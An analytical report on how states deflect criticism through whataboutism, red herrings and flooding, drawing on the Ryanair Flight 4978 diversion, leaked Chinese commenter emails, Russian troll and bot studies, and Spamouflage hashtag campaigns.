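# Deflection in State Influence Operations and the Role of Language Models

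## What is deflection, and how does it differ from denial or rebuttal?

Deflection is any response to criticism that moves attention away from it instead of answering it. States mostly do this in three ways. Whataboutism responds to an accusation by accusing the critic, or someone the critic favours, of a similar fault. A red herring raises an irrelevant subject. Flooding means posting so much other material that the criticism becomes hard to find in a hashtag, comment thread or search results. Denial and rebuttal, by contrast, stay on the subject. A denial asserts that the accusation is false, and a rebuttal offers reasons or evidence against it.

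A government can deflect openly or in disguise. State propaganda is persuasion that a government or its media publish under their own name, such as a ministry statement or a bulletin on state television. In this report, an influence operation is an organised effort by or for a state to shape opinion or political outcomes. It is covert when it hides who is behind it, often through personas, which are invented identities such as a fake journalist or an ordinary-looking citizen. Social media platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are, and can remove such accounts whatever they post. All these operators can now generate material with language models, the AI systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT, but deflection, denial and rebuttal are far older than these systems.

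### One accusation, five replies

On 23 May 2021, Belarusian air traffic controllers falsely told the crew of Ryanair Flight 4978, from Athens to Vilnius, that there was a bomb on board, and recommended that they land in Minsk. Police there arrested two passengers, the opposition journalist Roman Protasevich and his girlfriend. The European Union and the United States condemned the diversion and threatened sanctions. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, later concluded that the threat was deliberately false and that senior Belarusian officials had instructed the controllers to pass it on (ICAO, 2022). Russia's representative objected to naming Belarus as the source.

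Russia had taken Belarus's side from the start. On 24 May its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, complained that Western governments had "reacted differently to similar events", according to *Russian FM* (2021), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. Her first example was the landing of the Bolivian president's plane in Vienna in July 2013. Evo Morales was flying home from Moscow, and Bolivia alleged that France, Italy, Portugal and Spain had withdrawn permission to cross their airspace because of a false rumour that Edward Snowden, the fugitive American intelligence contractor, was on board. Morales spent about 13 hours in Vienna, and the French president expressed regret and blamed "conflicting information", according to DW's *'Apologies are not enough'* (2013).

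The table compares that reply with the alternatives. Russian officials or state media used the rebuttal, the whataboutism and the red herring, while the denial and the flood are hypothetical.

| Reply | What it looks like for Flight 4978 | What it does with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "Nobody forced the plane to land." | Contradicts it, without reasons |
| Rebuttal | The pilot chose to land because of a bomb threat, and the controllers followed international rules. | Contests it with claims that an investigator can check |
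| Whataboutism | Western states brought down Morales's plane in 2013, and nobody punished them. | Leaves it standing and turns to the critic's record |
| Red herring | Protasevich has far-right sympathies. | Leaves it standing and turns to the victim's politics |
| Flood | Hundreds of posts about football and beach holidays appear under the hashtag that carries Protasevich's name. | Leaves it standing where few people will find it |

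The rebuttal was false. The Belarusian authorities produced an e-mail in which "Hamas soldiers" threatened the flight, but the Dossier Center, an investigative group, established that the e-mail reached Minsk airport 27 minutes after controllers had warned the crew, according to Prospect's *Russia is trying to whitewash the Belarus Ryanair hijacking* (2021). But the Morales comparison refers to a real event. Deflection and falsehood are therefore separate faults, and a fact-checker looking for untrue statements would catch the rebuttal but might well miss the deflection.

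Real statements also tend to mix these replies. Zakharova's commentary opened with the rebuttal, then called the arrest an internal matter of Belarus, listed the Morales case and several other precedents, and finished by praising Belarus's readiness to share its evidence. Measuring deflection therefore requires classifying individual claims rather than whole documents.

The difference between whataboutism and a red herring depends on how similar the fault raised in reply is to the one originally alleged, though usage varies. Prospect's commentary defines whataboutism as a counter-accusation on an *unrelated* issue, which would erase the distinction. In this report, whataboutism requires a similar fault. By that standard, a Hungarian official responded with red herrings when 38 states protested against discrimination toward LGBTQ people. The official cited riots in France, gang wars in Sweden,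 drugs in the Netherlands and unfair elections in the United States (Lieblich 2024, *Whataboutism in International Law*).

### Three levels, three kinds of evidence

Deflection can work through a single reply, the choice of topics, or the volume of posts. Evidence that settles a question about one of these is nearly useless for the other two.

A reader can judge whether a single reply, such as the Morales comparison, answers the accusation by reading the two together. To find out whether the reply also changes minds, researchers can show one group the accusation with the comparison, show another group the accusation alone, and compare their opinions. Experiments of this kind have been run with American survey respondents.

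Deflection through the choice of topics is harder to identify, because each item can look like ordinary news or comment. On the day of Zakharova's commentary, TASS, the Russian state news agency, carried the same comparison from Leonid Slutsky, who chaired the foreign affairs committee of the lower house of parliament. State-controlled media repeated it, along with the story about Protasevich's politics. Then, on 30 May, a Ryanair flight from Dublin to Kraków made an unscheduled landing in Berlin over a possible security threat. According to EU vs Disinfo (2021), an EU project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, Zakharova asked on Facebook the next morning why NATO had made no statement about that landing. Showing that an outlet is changing the subject requires measuring the share of coverage each topic gets in a large sample, then comparing it with what the outlet covered before the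 criticism began and what outlets with no stake in the matter covered at the same time. Even a well-documented shift in coverage doesn't show that the audience's attention shifted too.

When deflection works by volume, the content of any one post hardly matters. Even holiday photographs can serve the purpose if there are enough of them to bury other material. The useful evidence is post counts, timing, links between accounts and, above all, a record of what people saw when they searched. That record is needed because a network can post tens of thousands of messages and still fail to flood the results if a platform's ranking system pushes them out of sight. Platforms hold much of this data.

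One person can also produce something like a flood. Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, give the example of a couple discussing a dishwasher. One proposes buying it, and the other asks about the cost, then the heat, the noise, the water, the electricity bill, and the residue on the glasses. Each question is reasonable and none is decisive, yet the proposal looks weaker with each one. Someone who checks the questions one at a time will miss the problem, because it comes from their accumulation.

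### From "you too" to whataboutism

Logicians call this move *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", a phrase used in English since the early seventeenth century. The modern word, "whataboutism", grew out of the conflict in Northern Ireland. In 1974, a letter writer in *The Irish Times* complained of "the Whatabouts", people who answered every condemnation of the IRA with a list of wrongs by the other side. The journalist Edward Lucas popularised "whataboutism" in *The Economist* in 2007 and 2008 to describe a Soviet habit that Russia had kept.

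The Soviets drew their material mostly from American racism. *Moscow's Long History of Turning the Tables on Washington* (Elliott, 2021) recounts how Soviet propagandists in 1932 took up the cause of the Scottsboro Boys, nine Black teenagers facing false rape charges in Alabama. That campaign was an accusation in its own right, and the tactic became whataboutism when Soviet diplomats used the same kind of material to answer American complaints. According to Elliott, the retort about lynching was so predictable that State Department staff expected it before every summit. A 1950 department memo warned that no American problem drew more attention abroad than the treatment of racial minorities, and it recommended publicising improvements. Vladimir Putin used the same tactic in Geneva in June 2021, a few weeks after the Minsk arrests. When asked about political violence and the jailing of the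 opposition leader Alexei Navalny, he brought up shootings in American cities, CIA black sites and Guantanamo Bay. Elliott complains that the tactic "isn't entirely false".

Democracies do this too. When South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel, an Israeli government spokesperson replied that South Africa had backed Sudan's Omar al-Bashir after his indictment for genocide in Darfur. A South African official had defended a plan to avoid arresting Putin, who was wanted by the International Criminal Court, by pointing out that the court never indicted Tony Blair or George W. Bush. Lieblich calls this variant *illi quoque* ("they too"), in which the critic is accused of tolerating the same wrong in others. Zakharova used both variants. She pointed out that European states had themselves diverted Morales's plane, and claimed that the West had kept quiet in 2016 when Ukraine ordered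 a Belarusian airliner back to Kyiv to arrest a passenger.

### When the comparison is fair

Whataboutism fails as a defence of the act. Even if four European governments wronged Morales, Belarus still wronged the passengers of Flight 4978. Lieblich allows narrow exceptions, mainly where international law lets a state respond to an earlier violation with a countermeasure, but Belarus could not claim that exception because it was not a party to the Morales affair.

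Philosophers dispute whether the comparison can show anything else. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, accepts that the textbook version is irrelevant to the issue but argues that many real versions bear on it indirectly. Hypocrisy can be evidence that speakers are insincere or incompetent on the subject, or that their proposal is unworkable. For example, a doctor who smokes may be right about smoking, but a patient can still reasonably wonder whether the doctor's advice is sincere or workable.

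Barceló Aspeitia (2020), in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, offers a sharper test, using a scene from a television drama. A wedding planner refuses to serve a gay couple because her religion forbids helping sinners marry. A lawyer gets her to admit that she has planned weddings for divorced people, whom Jesus condemned explicitly. If the planner promised to turn away divorcees too, she would be consistent, but the lawyer would be no more satisfied, because his point was that religion was never her real reason. Barceló Aspeitia argues that a person who points out an inconsistency in this way is expressing a suspicion that the stated reasons are not the actual ones, and that this is legitimate when the suspicion is justified. Suspicion needs less evidence than belief. When nothing supports the suspicion, pointing out the inconsistency is a distraction, and Barceló Aspeitia uses the term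 whataboutism only for such cases.

Barceló Aspeitia therefore disagrees with the argumentation theorist Frans van Eemeren, who counts an inconsistency only if both halves occur within the same discussion. Van Eemeren's condition would exclude the Morales comparison, since nobody debating Minsk had mentioned Vienna. Barceló Aspeitia replies that people bring new and relevant facts into arguments all the time. That seems right, so nobody can reject a comparison merely for changing the case under discussion.

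Other objections concern the move's effect on a conversation. Tracy Bowell, a philosopher who also recognises both fair and fallacious uses, notes that whataboutism redirects attention from the case being discussed. Lieblich takes up her idea of "argumentative harm", which is that a deflection can derail a debate and waste everyone's time, whatever its motive. A comparison could therefore pass Barceló Aspeitia's test and still do harm. Casey and Aikin add that the whataboutist often treats moral judgement as a ranking, in which a lesser wrong must wait until the greater ones have been dealt with. But nobody can rank wrongs without first examining each one, which is all the original critic was doing.

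Lieblich's own answer depends on who is criticising. A critic's inconsistency matters little between private parties, but a critic who exercises something like public power, by enforcing rules on behalf of the international community, owes the targets of that enforcement some consistency. A relevant comparison may then shift the burden to the critic to explain why the cases differ, but it should not automatically outweigh the wrong under discussion.

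Sanctions in defence of civil aviation look like public power of this kind, so the question about Morales deserved an answer. Prospect gave a decent one, noting that his was not a passenger flight, that his own pilots asked to land in Vienna, and that nobody invented a bomb threat. The charge is still partly right, because on Bolivia's account four governments closed their airspace to a head of state over a rumour about a wanted man. This is fair evidence that those four applied the principle selectively, but weak evidence that they were insincere about Minsk. It doesn't count against Lithuania, where the flight diverted to Minsk had been heading, because Bolivia had not accused Lithuania of anything. The Berlin comparison is much weaker, because nobody forced that plane to land.

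### What a removal rule would have to judge

The same ministry made the Morales and Berlin comparisons within eight days, in the same form and in defence of the same act. A moderator enforcing a rule against whataboutism would have to tell them apart by finding out what happened over Europe in 2013, deciding how closely it resembled the Minsk diversion, and judging whether Western governments meant what they said. Specialists do not agree on the test, and a platform would have to apply one to millions of posts in dozens of languages.

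A ban would wrongly affect people with real grievances. Some states in the Global South complain that the warrant for Putin was selective, and Lieblich finds this hard to dismiss as mere abuse. Many private citizens with no government behind them make the same complaint. A ban would also shield powerful governments from charges of hypocrisy, which are sometimes true.

Rules about conduct avoid most of this. If a hundred fake accounts posing as Lithuanian travellers had posted the Morales comparison, a platform could have removed them for lying about who they were, without taking a view on Morales. It could treat a flood of holiday photographs from linked accounts the same way. Zakharova made the comparison under her own name, so she would not have broken such a rule.

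## Do governments' paid commenters argue at home or change the subject?

In the best-documented Chinese case, paid commenters changed the subject and hardly ever argued. Russian commenters argue much more. Most of the evidence comes from leaks and patterns in account activity, because the commenters pose as ordinary citizens and their employers rarely discuss them.

China's government commenters are popularly known as the fifty-cent army, after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, changed their minds about what these commenters do after reading reports that one group had sent to its superiors. They had initially believed, as journalists, activists and most academics had for years, that the commenters defended the government and attacked its critics.

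### One district's emails

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the southern province of Jiangxi. Commenters had emailed the office copies of their posts to claim credit for finished assignments. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from the archive. More than 200 government bodies wrote nearly all of them, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. The propaganda office wrote about a fifth. The researchers found no evidence that commenters received a fifty-cent fee, and guess that they posted as part of their jobs.

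The researchers sorted the posts into five categories. Taunting covers insults to foreign countries and comparisons that flatter China. Argument covers anything that takes a side in a dispute, such as a post objecting that a supposedly cheap New York villa was a warehouse hours from the city. Non-argumentative praise includes thanks for a housing policy. Factual reporting includes notices about toll-free motorways. Cheerleading covers patriotic slogans, tributes to revolutionary martyrs and posts like "I love China". Whataboutism would fall under taunting or argument.

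In a random sample of 200 leaked posts, the researchers found no taunting or argument. For the full set, they used ReadMe, software that learns from hand-sorted posts and then estimates each category's share without labelling individual posts. This avoids a common problem in which a program labels most posts correctly but still gets the totals badly wrong.

Commenters might have reported only their more cheerful work. To check, the researchers downloaded 167,977 posts from the 498 accounts in the emails that were active on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. They then looked for commenters outside the leak, treating an account as suspect if it had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded something from the local government's Weibo page. They applied this rule to the rest of Zhanggong and to a random sample of 100 counties with similar propaganda departments. For comparison,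 they also sorted 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the fifty-cent army.

| Posts | Cheerleading | Non-argumentative praise | Factual reporting | Argument | Taunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people whom other users accused | 5% | 22% | 8% | 36% | 29% |
| Reported in the leaked emails | 80% | 14% | very few | almost none | almost none |
| From Weibo accounts named in the emails | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% | almost none |
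| From suspect accounts in Zhanggong | 57% | 22% | 16% | almost none | 4% |
| From suspect accounts in 100 counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |

Argument and taunting make up 65% of the posts by people publicly accused of being paid commenters, and at most 8% of the posts in any other row of the table. Public accusations do not reliably identify paid commenters. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank.

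The figures for the 100 counties depend on a guess about who runs the accounts, so the researchers asked the account holders. Posing as ordinary users, they sent private messages that praised a comment as inspiring and asked whether its writer had experience of online commenting or "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. Of those who replied, 59% of the suspected commenters said yes, as did 57% of known commenters from the leak and 19% of ordinary users. The first two rates are close, as you would expect if all the suspected commenters were real ones. But only 6.5% of people replied, and the researchers withheld the sample sizes to protect respondents, so readers can't tell how close the match really is.

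### How one district became 448 million posts

King and colleagues estimate that the government wrote 448 million such posts in 2013. They scaled up from Zhanggong in four steps:

1. The emails contain 30,215 posts from a single year.
2. Zhanggong had 1,031 accounts that fitted the rule, of which 202 appear in the emails. If the emails captured the same fraction of posts as of accounts, the district's total was 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202, or about 154,000.
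3. That is 0.531 posts for each of the district's roughly 290,000 internet users. At the same rate, Jiangxi province would have produced 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing the provincial total by the number of internet users in Jiangxi gives a rate per user, which the researchers apply to China's 618 million users.

The arithmetic seems to contain a slip, because the provincial total assumes about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi but the final division uses 14.68 million. With 20 million in both places, the national figure falls to about 328 million. The estimate that the government wrote one in every 178 posts on commercial sites also looks wrong, because it includes posts on government sites. The researchers' own figure of 212 million government posts on commercial sites, out of about 80 billion posts, gives a share closer to one in 380.

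Neither correction affects the findings about content. A bigger uncertainty is whether one district, Zhanggong, is representative of the country, and the researchers could not calculate a margin of error for that. If Zhanggong was typical, "hundreds of millions" is a fair summary.

### Is distraction the aim?

King and colleagues infer that the government wants to end arguments and draw attention away from anything that might bring crowds onto the streets. In earlier research, they found that Chinese censors tolerate a lot of criticism but remove posts that could start collective action. A government that fears crowds more than complaints has little reason to debate its critics, since a reply may only keep the discussion going. The propaganda office's guidance fits this view, since it told commenters to promote stability "through positive publicity" and to guide opinion during "emergency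 events", a term that in official usage includes protests.

The timing of the posts also suggests that they were meant to change the subject. They came in bursts, the most telling of which followed riots in Shanshan, in the far western region of Xinjiang, in the summer of 2013. At 5:30 one evening, the Zhanggong office circulated an email that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang and identified the riots as terrorism. At 8:00, it reported to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on topics such as local economic development and the "China Dream", Xi Jinping's slogan for national revival. The burst totaled about 1,100 posts. Another 3,500 posts, on good governance and similar themes, appeared immediately after an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, in 2014.

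But a propaganda office might produce cheerful posts out of habit. Six of the eight bursts the researchers labelled coincided with holidays, political meetings, an anniversary or a national propaganda campaign. The largest, with more than 18,000 posts about martyrs and veterans, came at Qingming, the festival when families visit graves. Officials would probably honour martyrs then whether or not anyone feared a protest. The researchers answer that Qingming is a sensitive date, partly because it draws attention to the people killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and that the authorities had warned local governments to be vigilant. That is true, but a burst at Qingming still fits both explanations.

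The explanations predict different things about unscheduled events, but the evidence on these is two bursts with about a tenth of the posts. King and colleagues found the bursts first and then looked for events to explain them. A stronger test would start from a list of riots and accidents and check how often a burst followed. Without that test, the Urumqi burst could be a coincidence, though the Shanshan burst probably isn't, given the two emails on the same evening.

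Another possibility is that commenters were trying to please their bosses. They sent their posts to the office to claim credit, and the office reported to its own superiors. More than half of the posts whose location is known were comments on government websites, which seem a poor place to distract potential rioters. "I love China" is also safer for a tax official to write than a reply to a critic, which takes some skill and could go wrong. A wish to please bosses would explain the content of the posts quite well without any grand strategy, though not the sudden effort after Shanshan. The two motives can coexist, since an office may order posts as a distraction while its staff write them to meet a quota.

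King and colleagues consider other explanations for the posts. They doubt that the posts signal that the state is watching, because readers don't know which posts are official. They accept that cheerful posts might make people feel better about the government, but expect the effect to be small. They also reject the idea that the posts dilute negative opinion, since posts on unrelated subjects leave the balance of views on any given issue unchanged. This last argument is less convincing, because flooding doesn't depend on changing that balance.

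The *Global Times*, a newspaper published by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, responded to an early draft with a Chinese-language editorial defending public opinion guidance. King and colleagues treat the editorial as nearly confirming their results, partly because it disputed none of their main conclusions. This reading is generous because, although the editorial presented this guidance as a way to contain issues that spread rapidly online, a government could pursue that goal by arguing or censoring as well as by distracting.

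### Chinese commenters who argue

Other evidence suggests that some commenters do argue. *Manufacturing Consent in Cyberspace* (Han 2015) draws on leaked documents, official media, interviews and several years of daily observation of Chinese forums. In 2011, for example, the state oil company Sinopec covertly used commenters to defend rising petrol prices, a contested subject. In *Contesting Cyberspace in China*, Han finds that both state-sponsored and spontaneous pro-government commenters denigrate dissenters and barrage opposition voices.

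Paid commenters are hard to tell apart from the many Chinese nationalists who argue with the government's critics for free, and whom other users routinely accuse of being paid. King and colleagues complain that Han had to identify some official commenters by feel, such as by whether a post "smelled" of propaganda. Their own sample of accused users suggests how misleading such signs can be. This problem weakens general impressions of what paid commenters say, but it does not apply to campaigns traced to their sponsors, such as Sinopec's.

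Differences between agencies could explain much of the disagreement. Han argues that local propaganda offices, ministries, universities and state companies took up commenting more or less separately, each with its own priorities. Nankai University had two student groups. One, under the party's propaganda department, monitored and deleted posts, and the other, under the student affairs office, tried to steer opinion covertly. Pay also varied. The city of Changsha, which began hiring commenters in 2004, paid a monthly salary plus half a yuan per post, so the fifty-cent rumour was true there. King and colleagues find signs of central direction. In Zhanggong, commenters opened 156 accounts in the month of a 2014 meeting on internet security led by Xi, compared with a monthly average of about eight. But even if central leaders called for more activity, each agency could still have decided what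 to post.

The Communist Youth League's volunteers seem the most likely to argue rather than change the subject. *A Different Kind of Army*, a study of official documents by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the league set out in 2015 to recruit millions of "network civilization volunteers", many of them students. One district in Shandong told its volunteers to "resolutely resist, actively refute, and actively report" statements it considered wrong. King and colleagues had suggested that the league and the police might work differently from Zhanggong's offices. The drive also began after the leaked emails end, so practice may have changed. However, the instructions don't prove that anyone followed them, and most of these recruits were unpaid.

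Paid commenters may also argue more in some places than in others, although argument was scarce in all of King and colleagues' samples. The researchers looked for accounts resembling the ones in Zhanggong, which interacted with a county government's Weibo page and had hardly any followers, so they would have missed a commenter who spent the day arguing on a university forum or a national news site.

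News sites seem to attract many government commenters. Miller (2016), in *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata*, analysed 70 million comments on 19 popular Chinese news websites and attributed about 15% of them to the government. This figure doesn't measure what the comments said, and the explanation remains plausible but unproven. Miller's method can also predict which part of the bureaucracy a commenter belongs to, so sorting each agency's comments into King and colleagues' categories would test the explanation directly.

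### Russian bots during protests

Evidence from Russia covers automated accounts as well as human ones. In *Why Botter*, Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2022) studied 1,516 pro-government bots (accounts run by software) that tweeted about Russian politics between 2015 and 2018. They compared ordinary days with two kinds of day that were difficult for the government: days with a street protest of at least 1,000 people, and days with a surge in online activity, when 15 opposition and independent accounts together posted at least five times their usual number of tweets. Only two of the 24 surges coincided with protests.

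The bots reacted more to the surges. Each posted about one extra tweet on a surge day, compared with about a quarter of a tweet on a protest day. They also retweeted a wider range of accounts during both, and the increase was roughly twice as large during surges. Stukal and colleagues interpret this as flooding, since a feed full of assorted news leaves less room for the opposition's message. Mentions of Putin rose by about half a tweet per bot during surges but fell during protests. Mentions of Navalny, which the researchers assume were hostile, rose slightly during protests and barely changed during surges.

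These changes are small, about 1,500 extra tweets on a surge day across all the bots studied. They suggest that the bots mostly added noise rather than attacking the best-known opponent, but counts of names and retweets can't show how often the bots argued. The comparison with China is also loose, because Stukal and colleagues measure "cheerleading" by mentions of Putin, whereas King and colleagues put praise of current leaders in a separate category from cheerleading.

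The motive is uncertain here as well. Stukal and colleagues note that politicians and businesspeople may run pro-government bots to show loyalty or to justify their funding. A surge in opposition activity would be a good time to do either, even if nobody planned to distract the public.

### Russian trolls and the Nemtsov murder

On 27 February 2015 a gunman killed Boris Nemtsov, a prominent opposition politician, near the Kremlin. The next day the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company known as the troll factory, switched its commenters from Ukraine to the murder. Kurowska and Reshetnikov (2018), in *Neutrollization*, compared leaked instructions with posts from accounts on the company's shift lists. Commenters were to suggest that Ukrainian officials might be involved, that the opposition was exploiting the death, and that the United States was using it as an excuse to interfere.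 They also received keywords to make the posts easier to find.

One account published three posts that day, one for each theme. Another covered all three in a single post, which named Nemtsov's own allies, American security services and Ukraine as possible culprits. Other accounts from the company replied in agreement, so some discussions consisted almost entirely of trolls talking to each other. When an outsider asked one troll whether it was being paid, another mocked the question and went back to defending Putin.

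Kurowska and Reshetnikov use the term "neutrollization" for a tactic in which trolls piled up suspicions and insults until a sincere person saw no point in joining in. On their account, the trolls were not trying to win people over to a position. A reader made much the same observation under a 2013 newspaper interview with a former troll, complaining that ten idiotic comments usually followed each relevant one and that the wish to say anything meaningful disappeared. A former employee told the researchers that the first priority was for posts to be popular, and the second was for them to be pro-government, or at least not openly anti-government.

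Still, the Nemtsov posts stayed on the subject of the murder, unlike the Zhanggong posts after Shanshan. The trolls were instructed to show that the killing did not serve the authorities' interests, which is an ordinary attempt at rebuttal. The posts deflected by directing suspicion at the government's opponents. The posts' theories were compatible enough that someone who only wanted readers to believe the Kremlin was innocent might have written the same things. Kurowska and Reshetnikov examined fewer than ten accounts in detail, so their evidence is stronger on how the trolls worked on one story than on whether meaninglessness was the goal.

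### Arguments on VKontakte

Russian officials announced in July 2023 that the Internet Research Agency had shut down (Markelov, 2025, *Amplifying doubt*), but pro-government commenting continued. In *Bots On Russian Social Media*, Sokolova analysed 7.3 million comments posted in 2023 by 120,000 accounts on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. The monitoring project Botnadzor had identified the accounts as inauthentic. Sokolova calls all of them bots, although some are people working in "bot farms". These accounts wrote 22% of all comments in 45 large news communities.

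Nearly three quarters of the 7.3 million comments came from a group that Sokolova calls "evil" Kremlin bots, which were probably operated by people. About half of that group's comments were about the war in Ukraine or the West's part in it. Just over a fifth were reactions to other users, ranging from agreement to abuse, such as calling someone a pig or a loser. Sokolova considers policing discussions the group's main job. Judging by these figures, it was a large part of the job, but not obviously the main one. Many of the other comments mocked Ukraine or blamed the West, and would probably count as taunting or argument in King and colleagues' scheme. A smaller group of pro-government accounts, probably automated, posted friendly remarks about life in Russia and the country's desire for peace, which is closer to the Zhanggong style.

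The operators chose their personas with some care. About two thirds of the "evil" accounts had female personas, often aged 24 to 30, although young women are among the Russians least likely to support the war.

Some of the contrast between Russia and China may come from where researchers looked. Botnadzor concentrates on news and political pages, where people argue anyway, and it picks out pro-government accounts partly by what they say. It might therefore miss an official who posted only holiday greetings on a town's website. But argument was rare even in the Chinese samples from Weibo, a commercial site full of political talk. The difference in style therefore seems real, at least between local Chinese officials in 2013 and 2014 and Russian commenters during a war.

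## How do covert operations deflect criticism abroad?

Abroad, a government can't delete its critics' posts, so it competes with them. Chinese covert networks have mostly done this by filling critics' hashtags with other material, and sometimes by accusing the United States of similar wrongs. Russian state media and trolls have more often offered rival stories. Most of what outsiders know about the covert campaigns comes from platforms and from researchers who track suspicious accounts. They can be wrong, and in November 2022 many of them probably blamed the Chinese government for the work of ordinary spammers.

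### Spamouflage before language models

Most of the Chinese campaigns described here belong to Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts also called Dragonbridge. Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, named it in 2019 because it hid political posts among harmless ones, such as TikTok clips. *The 5-year Spam*, by Warren, Linvill and colleagues, combines 14 earlier reports with observations made at Clemson University to trace the network back to at least April 2017. Its first targets were the United States and Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire who had moved there and turned against the Communist Party. The operators took up the Hong Kong protests in 2019, then Covid-19, Xinjiang and Taiwan. By late 2022 they were posting about at least a dozen topics on more than a hundred platforms and websites, though real users hardly ever responded.

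The operators saved effort by reusing their own cartoons and videos with captions in several languages. They also created accounts in batches, hacked others, and took over some that had posted commercial spam. *Twitter's Hong Kong Archives* (2019), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes an account called "Joe" that had posted advertisements in Arabic and Indonesian before turning to Hong Kong's extradition bill.

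Investigators can more easily show that two campaigns share an operator than show who employs the operator. When the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, attributed a network that harassed female Asian journalists to the Chinese state, its evidence included posts denying abuses in Xinjiang and profile pictures like those of earlier Spamouflage accounts. Axios' *China-linked Twitter harassment targets female Asian journalists outside China* (2022) reports that most of the tweets also appeared during business hours in China. A private contractor would leave much the same traces, and *How China Uses Contractors to Spread Propaganda on Facebook and Twitter* (Xiao, Mozur and Beltran, 2021) describes documents in which Chinese officials hire companies for such work.

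Stronger evidence came in April 2023, when American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security over a disinformation campaign against dissidents in the United States. The charges did not name Spamouflage, but Meta and private researchers believe it is linked to the campaign. Meta removed 7,704 accounts and 954 pages that year and called the network the largest cross-platform operation it had disrupted, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank. The network continued after the removals, and Graphika's *The #Americans* describes three linked sets of accounts posing as American voters before the 2026 midterm elections.

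### Filling the critics' hashtags

Before the Beijing Winter Olympics of February 2022, activists used the hashtag #GenocideGames to draw attention to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. In late October 2021, largely automated accounts began attaching it to posts about romance and American football. The Wall Street Journal's *Pro-China Twitter Accounts Flood Hashtag Critical of Beijing Winter Olympics* (2022) revealed the campaign using data from Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University. They counted more than 132,000 tweets with the hashtag between 20 October and 20 January, about 67% of which were no longer viewable. ADN America's summary of the findings, *Pro-China Twitter bots flood #GenocideGames hashtag with junk* (2022), reports that about 70% of the accounts had no followers and one in ten had used the hashtag in its first tweet.

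The 67% probably includes tweets that users deleted themselves, although Jeong's *Pro-China Twitter Accounts Dominate Anti-BeijingOlympic Hashtags* describes it as spam that Twitter deleted. Twitter said only that it had acted on some of the tweets. The evidence of Chinese involvement goes beyond the follower counts. Twitter told the Journal that the accounts belonged to a China-backed network it had identified in December, and the company could check login records that outside researchers could not.

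Accounts without followers can still affect what people find when they search. In *Paths to Influence*, Linvill and Warren (2023) treat an idea's prominence as its share of everything competing for attention, so an operator can make a criticism less prominent by adding other material. They argue that this suited Beijing, because evidence of the abuses was ample and engaging with it would only have publicised it. The operators may also have wanted Twitter's spam filters to detect them, since a hashtag full of obvious spam is less likely to trend.

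The same tactic had appeared under hashtags about Xinjiang. Linvill, Warren and colleagues, in *Xinjiang Nylon*, counted tweets from October 2021 and checked on 20 November which accounts Twitter had suspended:

| Hashtag | Tweets | From accounts later suspended | An account's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| #Xinjiang | 60,515 | 30% | 5.5% |
| #XinjiangCotton | 2,374 | 51% | 5.7% |
| #Uyghur | 20,237 | 20% | 3.1% |
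| #UyghurGenocide | 17,702 | 2% | 0.2% |

Some pro-China posts about Xinjiang were pure filler. *Understanding the Pro-China Propaganda and Disinformation Tool Set in Xinjiang* (Linvill and Warren, 2021) describes an account that hackers stole from a vice president at a private bank in Monaco, which then began praising Xinjiang's birch forests and fried noodles. Other posts were closer to rebuttal. Some showed videos of mechanised cotton harvests, implying that nobody needs forced labour, and others asked outright how it could be "forced labor". A user who searched for #forcedlabor might find either kind.

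The table suggests that the operators did not simply target the harshest criticism. They barely used #UyghurGenocide, the most accusatory of the four hashtags. #XinjiangCotton had little genuine discussion to bury, so Linvill and colleagues suggest that the operators wanted to spoil it before critics could make it popular. Perhaps they also preferred neutral hashtags, where undecided people might look. But they can't have been avoiding the word "genocide" altogether, because the #GenocideGames flood began that same month.

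Covert accounts also amplified open propaganda. When Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry official, tweeted a video of schoolchildren dancing in Xinjiang, 471 accounts shared it, and more than 12% of them had no followers. During the Olympics, all 281 reposts of a cartoon by an account called Spicy Panda came from fake-looking accounts. The cartoon accused the United States of using propaganda to "stain the Olympics". ProPublica's *How Bots and Fake Accounts Push China's Vision of Winter Olympic Wonderland* found that it attracted little other engagement. Spicy Panda also appeared to be connected to a state-linked media platform in Chongqing.

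### Accusing America of policing the world

On 12 September 2022, the human rights group Safeguard Defenders published a report alleging that China was running unofficial police stations in other countries. Spamouflage responded with both whataboutism and flooding. Its accounts posted cartoons accusing the United States and other Western powers of exercising power illegally beyond their borders. In one, Uncle Sam wears a US National Security Agency jacket and points a listening device at a globe. Warren and colleagues also found new accounts posting identical text about the subject at a high rate. They found nearly identical YouTube videos too, with comment sections full of other Spamouflage accounts.

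Eavesdropping and running a police station abroad are only broadly similar, in that both involve acting in another country without permission. The comparison is still close enough to count as whataboutism here, and the charge against the NSA has substance. But the cartoon also mentions Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the US government accuses of enabling espionage, so part of it answers a different accusation. Other posts called Safeguard Defenders a puppet of the US government, which attacks the critic without raising a similar fault.

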